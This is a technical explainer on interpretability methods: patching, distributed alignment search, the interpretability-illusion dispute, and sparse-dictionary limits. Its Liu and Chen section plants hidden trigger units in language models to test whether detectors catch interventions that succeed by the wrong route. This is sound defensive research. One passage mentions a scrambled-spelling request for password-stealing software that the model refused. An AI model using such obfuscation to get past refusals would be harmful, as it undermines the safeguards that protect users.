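Full patching, the ordinary form of activation patching, copies a component's whole activation from the model's run on one prompt (the source) into its run on another (the target). The copied activation is natural in that the model produces it on the source prompt, but it may conflict with everything the model has computed from the target prompt. For example, one attention head might signal that "John" is the repeated name while the others signal "Mary".

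Subspace patching replaces only part of an activation. For a single direction v, which is a vector of length 1, the formula is

patched activation = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v

Researchers patch directions because models often seem to store a concept along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron. For a direction v, the product v · h measures how far the activation h extends along v. The patch replaces the target activation's value along v with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. The patched activation combines parts of two activations and may resemble neither.

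Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the model might be using, with an intermediate variable such as "the repeated name came first". For each pair of source and target prompts, the researcher works out what the algorithm would answer on the target if this variable had the value it takes on the source. DAS then adjusts v, without changing the model, so that patching along v produces these answers as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which patching produces the algorithm's answer. DAS can also learn several perpendicular directions. Because training rewards only the final answer, DAS can learn any direction that produces it, regardless of the route the effect takes through the model.

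Researchers can also scale a feature from a sparse dictionary. If the feature has coefficient z and direction d, multiplying it by m adds (m − 1) · z · d to the activation and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) multiplied features by up to 15. How unusual the result is depends on the feature's coefficient on the prompt as well as the multiplier. Suppose the coefficient reaches at most 10 on ordinary text. Multiplying by 15 raises a coefficient of 0.5 to 7.5, which is still within the usual range, but raises a coefficient of 4 to 60, six times the usual maximum.

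### A route that opens only during the patch

Patching along a direction v can change the answer only if the source and target activations differ along v and a change along v can affect the output. A direction that the model uses to carry a concept meets both conditions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can also meet them by combining two components, one along which the source and target differ and another that can affect the output.

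In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The concept coordinate is 1 if the repeated name came first and −1 if it came second, but no later component uses it. The output coordinate determines the model's output, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The source activation is therefore (1, 0), the target activation is (−1, 0), and the output is 0 on both.

Patching the concept coordinate alone turns the target into (1, 0), and the output stays at 0 because nothing reads that coordinate. Patching the output coordinate alone replaces 0 with 0. Now take the direction (1, 1), which becomes (1, 1)/√2 when scaled to length 1. The source's value along it is 1/√2 and the target's is −1/√2, so they differ by √2. Multiplying √2 by (1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 1), and adding this to the target gives

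(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch changed the output from 0 to 1 by converting the prompts' difference in the concept coordinate into a change in the output coordinate. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the model sends the concept along (1, 1), although no ordinary prompt changes the output this way. In a real model, another component may carry the concept to the output, as the third number did in the example from Lamsiyah and colleagues. The patch then adds a new route beside the one the model uses.

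MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each block computes 3,072 hidden activations and uses a matrix to turn them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on the block's output. Activations can still differ between prompts along these dimensions, and DAS can combine a direction in which they differ with one that affects the output but hardly varies on ordinary prompts.

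### The name-order direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find two directions for name order at the last token, one in the hidden activation of the layer-8 MLP and one in the residual stream just after it. Both locations are between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little to the circuit.

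The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. On average, the two names have equal logits at 100%, and the wrong name has the higher logit above 100%.

| What the patch replaces | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

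In the MLP block, patching one direction removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole activation slightly increased it. Most of the effect of patching the single direction depended on the part of it that cannot affect the block's output. The two-coordinate example has the same pattern, since patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0.

The residual-stream direction hardly depended on its unread part, the part that the name movers do not use to decide where to attend. It was also similar to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.03 for random ones here. DAS had therefore found a direction that the known circuit uses. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is a safer place to search than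 an MLP block, because information can bypass the block but everything computed earlier at that position has to pass through the stream.

The researchers tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular names is an unlikely explanation. They also replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A block with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a large effect cannot show that the original block learned to represent them.

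### The dispute over the evidence

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions will be common but deny that they are illusions. They argue that nothing prevents the input from changing activations along directions the next layer ignores. A direction the model uses can therefore include a component that the next layer ignores, and finding such a component doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

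Wu and colleagues support this with a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, so patching its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5. They calculate that the output is only 1.8 once they remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output. By this test, the obviously correct direction would look like an illusion.

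However, the figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the remaining vector shorter than 1. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining vector to that length gives 5 again, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection. The misleading direction in this network also passes the test after rescaling. Only changes along (0, 2, 1) affect the output, so removing the part of either direction that has no effect leaves a vector along (0, 2, 1). This network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

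The objections to the evidence from real models are stronger. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing any answers. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the right name is still more likely.

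Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that the average logit difference starts at about 3.5 and that several components usually contribute to the same signal. Three components that each removed almost half of that difference would together reverse the answer. The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block.

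Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patching a direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's team trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model output the source's answer and not represent anything general about location.

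Whether the MLP direction is misleading depends on the claim. It supports the claim that a change there can influence the answer, but not that GPT-2 normally sends the name order through this MLP block, because replacing the block's whole activation did not move the answer towards the other name. The two sides may also disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

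### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a direction, a strong restriction that causal abstraction, the theory behind it, does not require. In this theory, a model implements an algorithm if researchers can match the model's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state affects the model in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm. This match, called an alignment map, is a rotation of the activation in DAS, but the theory allows any reversible function.

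In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, an unrestricted map can match a model to any algorithm that gives the same answers. Two of the conditions are that each layer's activation preserves all the information about the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently powerful map can then perform the algorithm itself. It can identify both prompts from their activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply an activation that makes the model give that answer.

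The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new prompts. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained small reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on prompts left out of training. They used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm first determines whether the names follow the pattern "A and B ... A" or "A and B ... B", then outputs the name that appears only once.

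The maps reached perfect interchange accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model.

The choice of map can also change a conclusion about where a model stores information. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. The intermediate comparisons seemed much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in the first when they used linear maps, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

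Restricting DAS to linear maps avoids the theorem but assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, and some evidence suggests that models store certain concepts nonlinearly. A researcher who needs a more flexible map can, as a control, fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model. If the map is equally accurate there, its accuracy on the trained model is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. Linear searches need this control too, because Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in an MLP block with random weights.

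### Harmless and harmful departures

Patched activations often differ from natural ones, and Grant and colleagues explain why with a geometric argument. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). A patch that takes one coordinate from (1, 0) and the other from (0, 1) can produce (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, patching produces points outside almost every shape except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

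The team also compared natural and altered activations for three methods used on language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and applying a version of DAS. With all three methods, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other.

Many such departures do no harm. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and W turns the added vector v into zero, then

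W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

In the two-coordinate example, changing the target from (−1, 0) to (−50, 0) moves it far from any natural activation but does not change the output. A large change can also be harmless if later layers respond only to a coordinate's sign, since values of 1 and 3 then have the same effect.

A departure from the model's normal states is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the expected answer. It can also cause a change that the test doesn't reveal. For example, an intervention meant to change the pronoun in a sentence might do so but also disrupt an ability that the test sentences don't require.

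Grant and colleagues stress that the harm of putting a model into a state it does not normally enter depends on the claim being made. An intervention may change what an intermediate layer computes without affecting the final output, which matters for a claim about that layer but not for one about the output.

They also trained DAS with a penalty on the distance between altered and natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the distance without lowering the intervention's accuracy. The penalty applies to harmless departures from natural activations as well as harmful ones, so a smaller average distance does not prove that a hidden route is gone.

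### Planting hidden routes

In an ordinary model, researchers don't know which interventions succeed by the wrong route, so they can't measure how well a detector identifies them. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden routes to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks. In the gender task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with a singular or plural verb.

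Each altered model had 24 units planted in a layer after the one intervened on. Each unit measures how far that layer's activation extends in one direction, and outputs zero until this value exceeds its highest value on any test prompt by a set margin. If the highest value is 5.0 and the margin is 0.2, the unit outputs 0 up to 5.2 and 0.8 at 6.0. The altered models therefore answer every test prompt exactly as before, but an intervention that pushes the activation far enough in a unit's direction switches that unit on.

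The planted routes differed in how visible they were. In some models, the units wrote directly to the output, and in others they drove one existing neuron or a group of 64. In the hardest version, the units influenced 128 existing neurons but kept each one within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Across 928 configurations, Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, patches along average differences and several forms of DAS. An intervention counted as a success if it produced the source's answer. They then switched the planted units off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through those units instead of the correct route.

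### Distance is a poor warning sign

The distance between an altered activation and natural ones does not reliably reveal wrong-route successes. Liu and Chen tested two measures: the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations (local-PCA distance). On the gender task, both had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, because wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough to trigger a planted route, while changing the answer by the model's own route often takes a larger one. Treating short distances as suspicious would not be reliable either, because on the agreement task some AUROCs for the Pythia models were slightly above 0.5.

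In their own test, they first record the normal range of each neuron in the MLP blocks after the intervention, using ordinary prompts with the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while clamping these neurons, setting any value outside its normal range to the nearest limit. The score is the amount by which clamping reduces the logit difference, divided by the typical logit difference on ordinary prompts. If an intervention produces a difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1 and the typical difference is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1.

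A second version moves the later activations towards similar natural ones before clamping them, which may also correct an unusual combination. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four models.

| Task and type of planted route | Local-PCA distance | Clamping | Moving, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, single neurons leave their range | 0.21–0.43 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
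| Agreement, single neurons leave their range | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Gender, only the combination is unusual | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Agreement, only the combination is unusual | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

Clamping worked well when single neurons left their normal range. Liu and Chen treat these cases mainly as a sanity check, because for some planted units clamping is almost the same as switching them off. When each neuron stayed in its normal range but the combination was unusual, the results depended heavily on the model and task. No version was reliable on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

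The high scores in the table are also averages of AUROCs computed separately for each configuration. When Liu and Chen pooled the GPT-2 gender results across configurations, clamping scored 0.68 to 0.77 for the visible routes, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 in the averages. Running one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware reduced its clamping score from 0.86 to 0.76. The ordering of the methods is more trustworthy than any single score.

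### DAS finds planted shortcuts

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the altered models. On the gender task, planted routes that visibly affected single neurons supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On the agreement task, this share of successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. High interchange accuracy therefore doesn't show that DAS has found the model's own mechanism, because the training does not favor that mechanism over an easier route.

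The strength of the intervention also matters. In a separate test, the researchers trained DAS on the unmodified models, so it could not have learned to use the planted routes. They then applied its direction to the altered models at 0.2 to 4 times the strength of a normal swap. On the gender task, the visible planted routes still dominated 31% to 77% of successes. This shows that a direction learned without a planted route can activate one when applied too strongly. The percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen designed many of the routes to respond to overshooting.

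On GPT-2, the researchers also trained DAS with a penalty for unusual activity in the later layers. On the gender task, this cut the share of successes that relied on visible planted routes from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked only when DAS could reach the model's own mechanism. When the researchers excluded the directions thought to carry the real signal, DAS succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted routes.

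### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models, where nobody knows the right answer. They marked a success as suspect if clamping removed more than one typical logit difference. For full patches, average-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

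The researchers also ran DAS without letting it use the direction it normally finds or the directions along which activations vary most. When they excluded only the usual DAS direction and the single most variable direction in Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes was suspect. The model may store the relevant information in more directions than the researchers excluded.

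Qwen was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes (32%) were suspect with one variable direction excluded, and 47 of 155 (30%) with four. On the gender task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 were suspect. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token in layer 20, and none came from the indirect-object task. The percentages are shares of successes, and restricted DAS succeeded on about 6% of the agreement trials, so the 49 suspect cases make up about 2% of those trials.

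Even these cases may not involve a wrong route, because clamping can cause later components to compensate, which distorts the measured effect. A low rate also does not rule out hidden routes. Liu and Chen applied the same rule to models with planted routes. It caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of activations was unusual. The 0.8% figure therefore applies only to routes that are visible in single neurons.

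The test also examined only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss routes through attention heads or other positions. In the two largest models, it examined only every second MLP block. The normal ranges came from the same sentence templates as the interventions, so a neuron that stays within its range may still behave unusually compared with how it behaves on other text.

### Choosing an intervention and its controls

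A researcher studying how GPT-2 uses name order can start by patching the full activation between two sentences that differ only in that order. If the full patch changes the answer, a direction inside the same activation may explain why. If patching the direction has an effect but the full patch does not, the result resembles the MLP case and needs a better explanation. Replacement values for features should also be values the model actually produces. A researcher can take a feature's coefficient from a matched sentence and report how it compares with the highest coefficients on ordinary text. A study that uses a multiplier such as 15 should also report the resulting coefficient.

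The researcher can then draw a dose curve by multiplying the change by a number s, where 0 means no intervention and 1 means a normal swap. Testing several values between 0 and 2 shows whether the effect appears within the range that ordinary prompts produce. If nothing happens until s reaches 1.8, the experiment may show that the direction can control the answer, but this is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. A smooth curve doesn't guarantee that the model uses it either. In the two-coordinate example, the patched activation is (s − 1, s), so the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as s does, and the curve looks normal.

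Researchers can test whether any disturbance as large as the intervention would change the answer by making equally large changes in random directions at the same layer and token. Activations barely vary along some directions on ordinary prompts, so it is better to choose random directions along which they vary about as much as they do along the tested one.

This comparison is too easy for a direction learned by DAS, because DAS has effectively searched a huge number of directions for the best one. The researcher should repeat the search after randomising the weights of the relevant part of the model, using the same prompts and training time. If DAS does equally well with the randomised weights, its success on the trained model is little evidence of what the model has learned.

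Checks on later layers come closest to testing the proposed mechanism. For the name-order direction, the researcher can measure whether the S-inhibition heads write to it on ordinary prompts and whether patching it shifts the name movers' attention. Clamping later neurons to their normal ranges then tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity. The researcher should also run the clamping test on a model deliberately given a route that depends on such activity, because an unchanged answer means little if the test can't detect that kind of route.

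## Using a sparse dictionary: what it leaves out

Scaling a feature changes only the part of an activation that the sparse dictionary can rebuild. The rest, called the reconstruction error, also reaches the later layers and can affect the answer, but researchers have no features to label in it. If they ignore it, they can blame a feature for damage that the dictionary caused, or conclude that a model lacks a concept that the dictionary failed to learn.

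### The training objective and the error

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds an activation h as b + Dz, researchers minimise the average of

‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ · penalty(z)

The first term is the squared length of the error, and λ sets how much accuracy training gives up to keep the coefficients few or small. Afterwards, the researcher can write any activation exactly as

h = b + Dz + e

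where e is the reconstruction error.

The penalty makes some error unavoidable. Suppose an activation contains a concept in amount a along a direction of length 1, and the penalty is λ times the size of the concept's coefficient z. The best coefficient minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept present in amount 1 gets a coefficient of 0.8, and a concept present in amount 0.2 or less gets a coefficient of 0. So e contains parts of concepts the dictionary has learned, as well as concepts it has not. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe designs that avoid this shrinkage, for instance by keeping a fixed number of coefficients at full size, but these designs also set the weakest coefficients to zero.

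The reconstruction error of a sparse dictionary is often large. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. On their 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features had a normalised error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. On Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token. Normalised error is usually a ratio of squared lengths. If it is here, the typical error is about a third as long as the signal on the smaller model (√0.115 = 0.34) and nearly half as long on Haiku.

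The 18-layer replacement model matched the original's most likely next token only half the time. That test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Other researchers report how much the model's loss rises, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A rise of 0.1 means this probability falls by about 10% on a typical token.

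As with interventions, the damage depends on the direction of e as well as its size, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and not to others. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team that tested SAEs on 113 classification datasets (described below), similarly warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness on other tasks.

### Separating a feature's effect from reconstruction damage

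A researcher can remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, which changes z to z′. One way to continue is to replace h by b + Dz′. This removes the feature, but it also removes e. The alternative is to add the error back:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

This edit changes the activation only along the feature's direction. The two methods can give very different results, as in this made-up case.

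| Activation passed to the later layers | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Original, h | 3.0 |
| Reconstruction, b + Dz | 2.4 |
| Reconstruction without the feature, b + Dz′ | 1.9 |

The reconstruction alone accounts for 0.6 of the 1.1 drop between the first and last rows. Removing the feature accounts for the other 0.5, if the two effects add. A researcher who compares only those two rows would attribute the whole drop to the feature.

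The error-preserving edit tests that assumption. If the effects add, it should give 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. If it gives 2.9, the feature matters much less while e is present, perhaps because e also carries the same information. If it gives 2.0, the feature matters more in the intact model than in the reconstructed one. A null edit, which leaves every coefficient unchanged, is also worth running. With the error-preserving method, it should reproduce the original output exactly. With plain replacement, it measures how much the reconstruction alone changes the output.

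However, keeping e may also keep part of the concept that the researcher wants to remove. In the shrinkage example, deleting the feature with coefficient 0.8 leaves 0.2 of the concept in the activation. This may be one reason why Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their usual values before the output changed. In one case, the model completed a fictional organisation's name, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". Reversing the sign of a feature for saying a word with "A" as its second letter had only a minor effect, while multiplying it by −5 had a clear one. Edits this strong again produce activations that ordinary prompts do not, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that keeping e doesn't prevent this.

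A researcher can test whether e contains a concept by training one probe on full activations and another on reconstructions, then comparing them. At Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this for harmful intent in users' requests. The probe trained on reconstructions was significantly worse on new kinds of prompts, so the SAE had evidently discarded relevant information.

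### Rare concepts and curved structures

Training averages the loss over all texts, so a feature for a rare concept lowers it very little. Suppose a feature would cut the squared error by 10 on one token in a million, an average benefit of 0.00001. A feature that cuts the error by only 0.1, but on one token in a hundred, has an average benefit of 0.001, a hundred times as much. A dictionary of limited size will therefore favour the common concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe training on more texts that contain the rare concept or giving those texts more weight, but both remedies require the researcher to know which concept is missing.

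A dictionary can miss almost all of a model's activity on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. At the scrambled words, almost everything in the attribution graph was reconstruction error, so they could not trace what had activated the features for refusal.

A dictionary can also have a feature for every case of a concept without showing how the cases are related. For example, a model might place the twelve months around a circle and find "three months later" by rotating a quarter turn. A dictionary could reconstruct the activations with one correctly labelled feature per month, but the list of features would not reveal the circle or the rotation.

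A sparse dictionary may also miss the geometry a model uses for addition. In a joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that transformers place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The researchers attribute the difference to the dictionary's training objective, which rewards preserving information but not its geometry.

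The lookup features may still correspond to a real step. Ameisen and colleagues show that no feature can detect directly from two digits that their sum is 5. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. If the first number contributes x and the second contributes y, then

[x(1) + y(4)] + [x(2) + y(3)] = [x(1) + y(3)] + [x(2) + y(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too. A feature active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and the same limit applies to a neuron with such a threshold. Some intermediate step is therefore necessary, but the argument doesn't show whether it is a lookup table or a rotation. Telling them apart would take an analysis of many additions at once, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt.

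### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some cases of its concept because a more specific feature already covers them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to leave a general feature inactive on some of the examples it describes. Suppose the activation for "New York" is c + n, where c is the direction for U.S. cities, n is what distinguishes New York, and the two are perpendicular and of length 1. With separate features for c and n, the activation needs two coefficients of 1, which total 2. A dictionary could instead learn one New York feature that points along c + n. If this feature also has length 1, the activation needs only one coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training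 pushes the dictionary toward the second solution, in which the general city feature is inactive on New York.

This makes several common inferences unreliable. A monitor that relies on the general feature would miss New York, and removing that feature would leave the information about U.S. cities intact in a sentence about New York. An inactive feature also does not show that the model has failed to recognise a city. Researchers cannot see this gap if they label the feature using only texts where it is active.

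To check for absorption, the researcher takes examples of the concept from an independent source, such as a list of cities, and records those on which the feature is inactive. If a linear probe trained on the other cities classifies the missed ones correctly, the information is still in the activation. The researcher then looks for features that are active on the missed cases and point partly along the general feature's direction. Removing such a feature while keeping e should lower the probe's output.

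Smith and colleagues consider Matryoshka SAEs a promising remedy. These SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which makes general features in the smallest one more likely to stay general.

The opposite problem occurs when a concept has no general feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In such cases they group related features by hand, and changing the dictionary's size can change which features are available to group.

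### Error nodes and inactive features

Attribution graphs are built from the same kind of features, so they have the same gaps. Reconstruction errors appear in them as error nodes, which have arrows leading out but none leading in. A researcher who traces a path back from the answer to an error node can see that the node influenced the answer, but not what produced the error.

Small gaps accumulate along a path. If features and input tokens supply 90% of the input at every step, they account for only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of a four-step path. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use separate scores for steps and whole paths. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors, and the replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 but replacement was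 only 0.61. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37, so reporting only completeness would make the two graphs look almost equally good.

Reducing the reconstruction error e does not necessarily improve the graph. Lindsey and colleagues gave transcoders for GPT-2 an extra linear route around the features, which lowered the error but generally did not raise the replacement score. They also report that on many prompts, error nodes kept them from tracing the important circuits.

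The graphs normally leave out inactive features too, even when their inactivity is part of the mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that represent being unable to answer a question. Other features suppress them when the question is about a well-known person. A graph would have to include the suppressed features to explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

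### Matching outputs by another computation

A transcoder could reproduce the outputs of MLP blocks through a different computation than the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With one transcoder per layer, the graph contains a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen one another over several layers. With a cross-layer transcoder, the repeated Copenhagen features are reduced to a few in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model does use the chain, the graph omits those steps of its computation.

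To measure such differences, the team made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement used for the graph, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which interactions matter, but a poor guide to the size of effects many layers later.

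Some successful perturbations support a graph more strongly than others. If feature A has an arrow directly to feature B, changing A while the attention weights stay fixed is almost certain to change B, because the arrow was calculated from the same fixed weights. It is more informative to test whether the change in B then alters feature C and the answer as predicted. The team also usually tried several layers for an intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. A stricter test would choose the layer using some prompts and measure the effect on others.

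### Tracing why a head attended where it did

Holding the attention weights fixed leaves a separate gap, and in some prompts those weights contain the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show why the model chose it.

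Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, repaired much of this. A head's attention score for an earlier position depends on the activation there, h_k, and the activation at the current position, h_q:

score = h_qᵀ W h_k

Writing both activations as sums of features, an offset and an error turns the score into a sum over pairs of terms, one from each activation, that interact through the head's matrix W. For example, a feature with coefficient 2 at the current position and one with coefficient 3 at the earlier position contribute 6 times the interaction of their directions through W. If that interaction is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each arrow, so a researcher can find the heads whose attention needs explaining.

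For the Sally prompt, the relevant heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the team suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only within the attention computation of the selected heads. The model then predicted other typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The intervention covered roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When the other heads' attention was held fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate.

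The method also revealed a mechanism the team had not expected. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two match, while another set responded to mismatches such as "red". Replacing some of the "yellow" signal with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question.

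On the multiple-choice question, heads attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there, and moving that feature to another option could change the model's choice. But error nodes hid the inputs from other words that activated the feature. The new method explained how the model finds the option it represents as correct, but not fully how it determines that the war ended in 1945.

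Competition between positions also remains hard to analyse. If two positions have scores of 4 and 2, the first receives 88% of the attention. Adding a third position with a score of 6 reduces the first position's share to 12%, although its score and the features behind it have not changed. The method can list the contributions at every position, but a researcher still has to search them by hand for the ones that mattered.

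Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer because the alternatives they tried accumulated more error. Unlike transcoders, these SAEs don't make the steps through MLP blocks linear, so the arrows through those blocks may be harder to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### Dictionary probes against ordinary probes

If a dictionary separates an activation into the model's own concepts, a classifier that uses a few of its features might be less likely to learn a shortcut than one that uses the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the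 full activations.

Some method will always win on some dataset by chance, so they tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's options would improve results overall. They picked the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes available and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also brought no average improvement when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. Validation data would be unreliable with wrong training labels, so for that case they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

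Selecting features did not keep classification accurate when the prompts changed. One feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

A weak baseline can make SAE probes look much better. In the main comparison, which used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's highest coefficient across the whole text raised the share to 19.6% on 60 datasets, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

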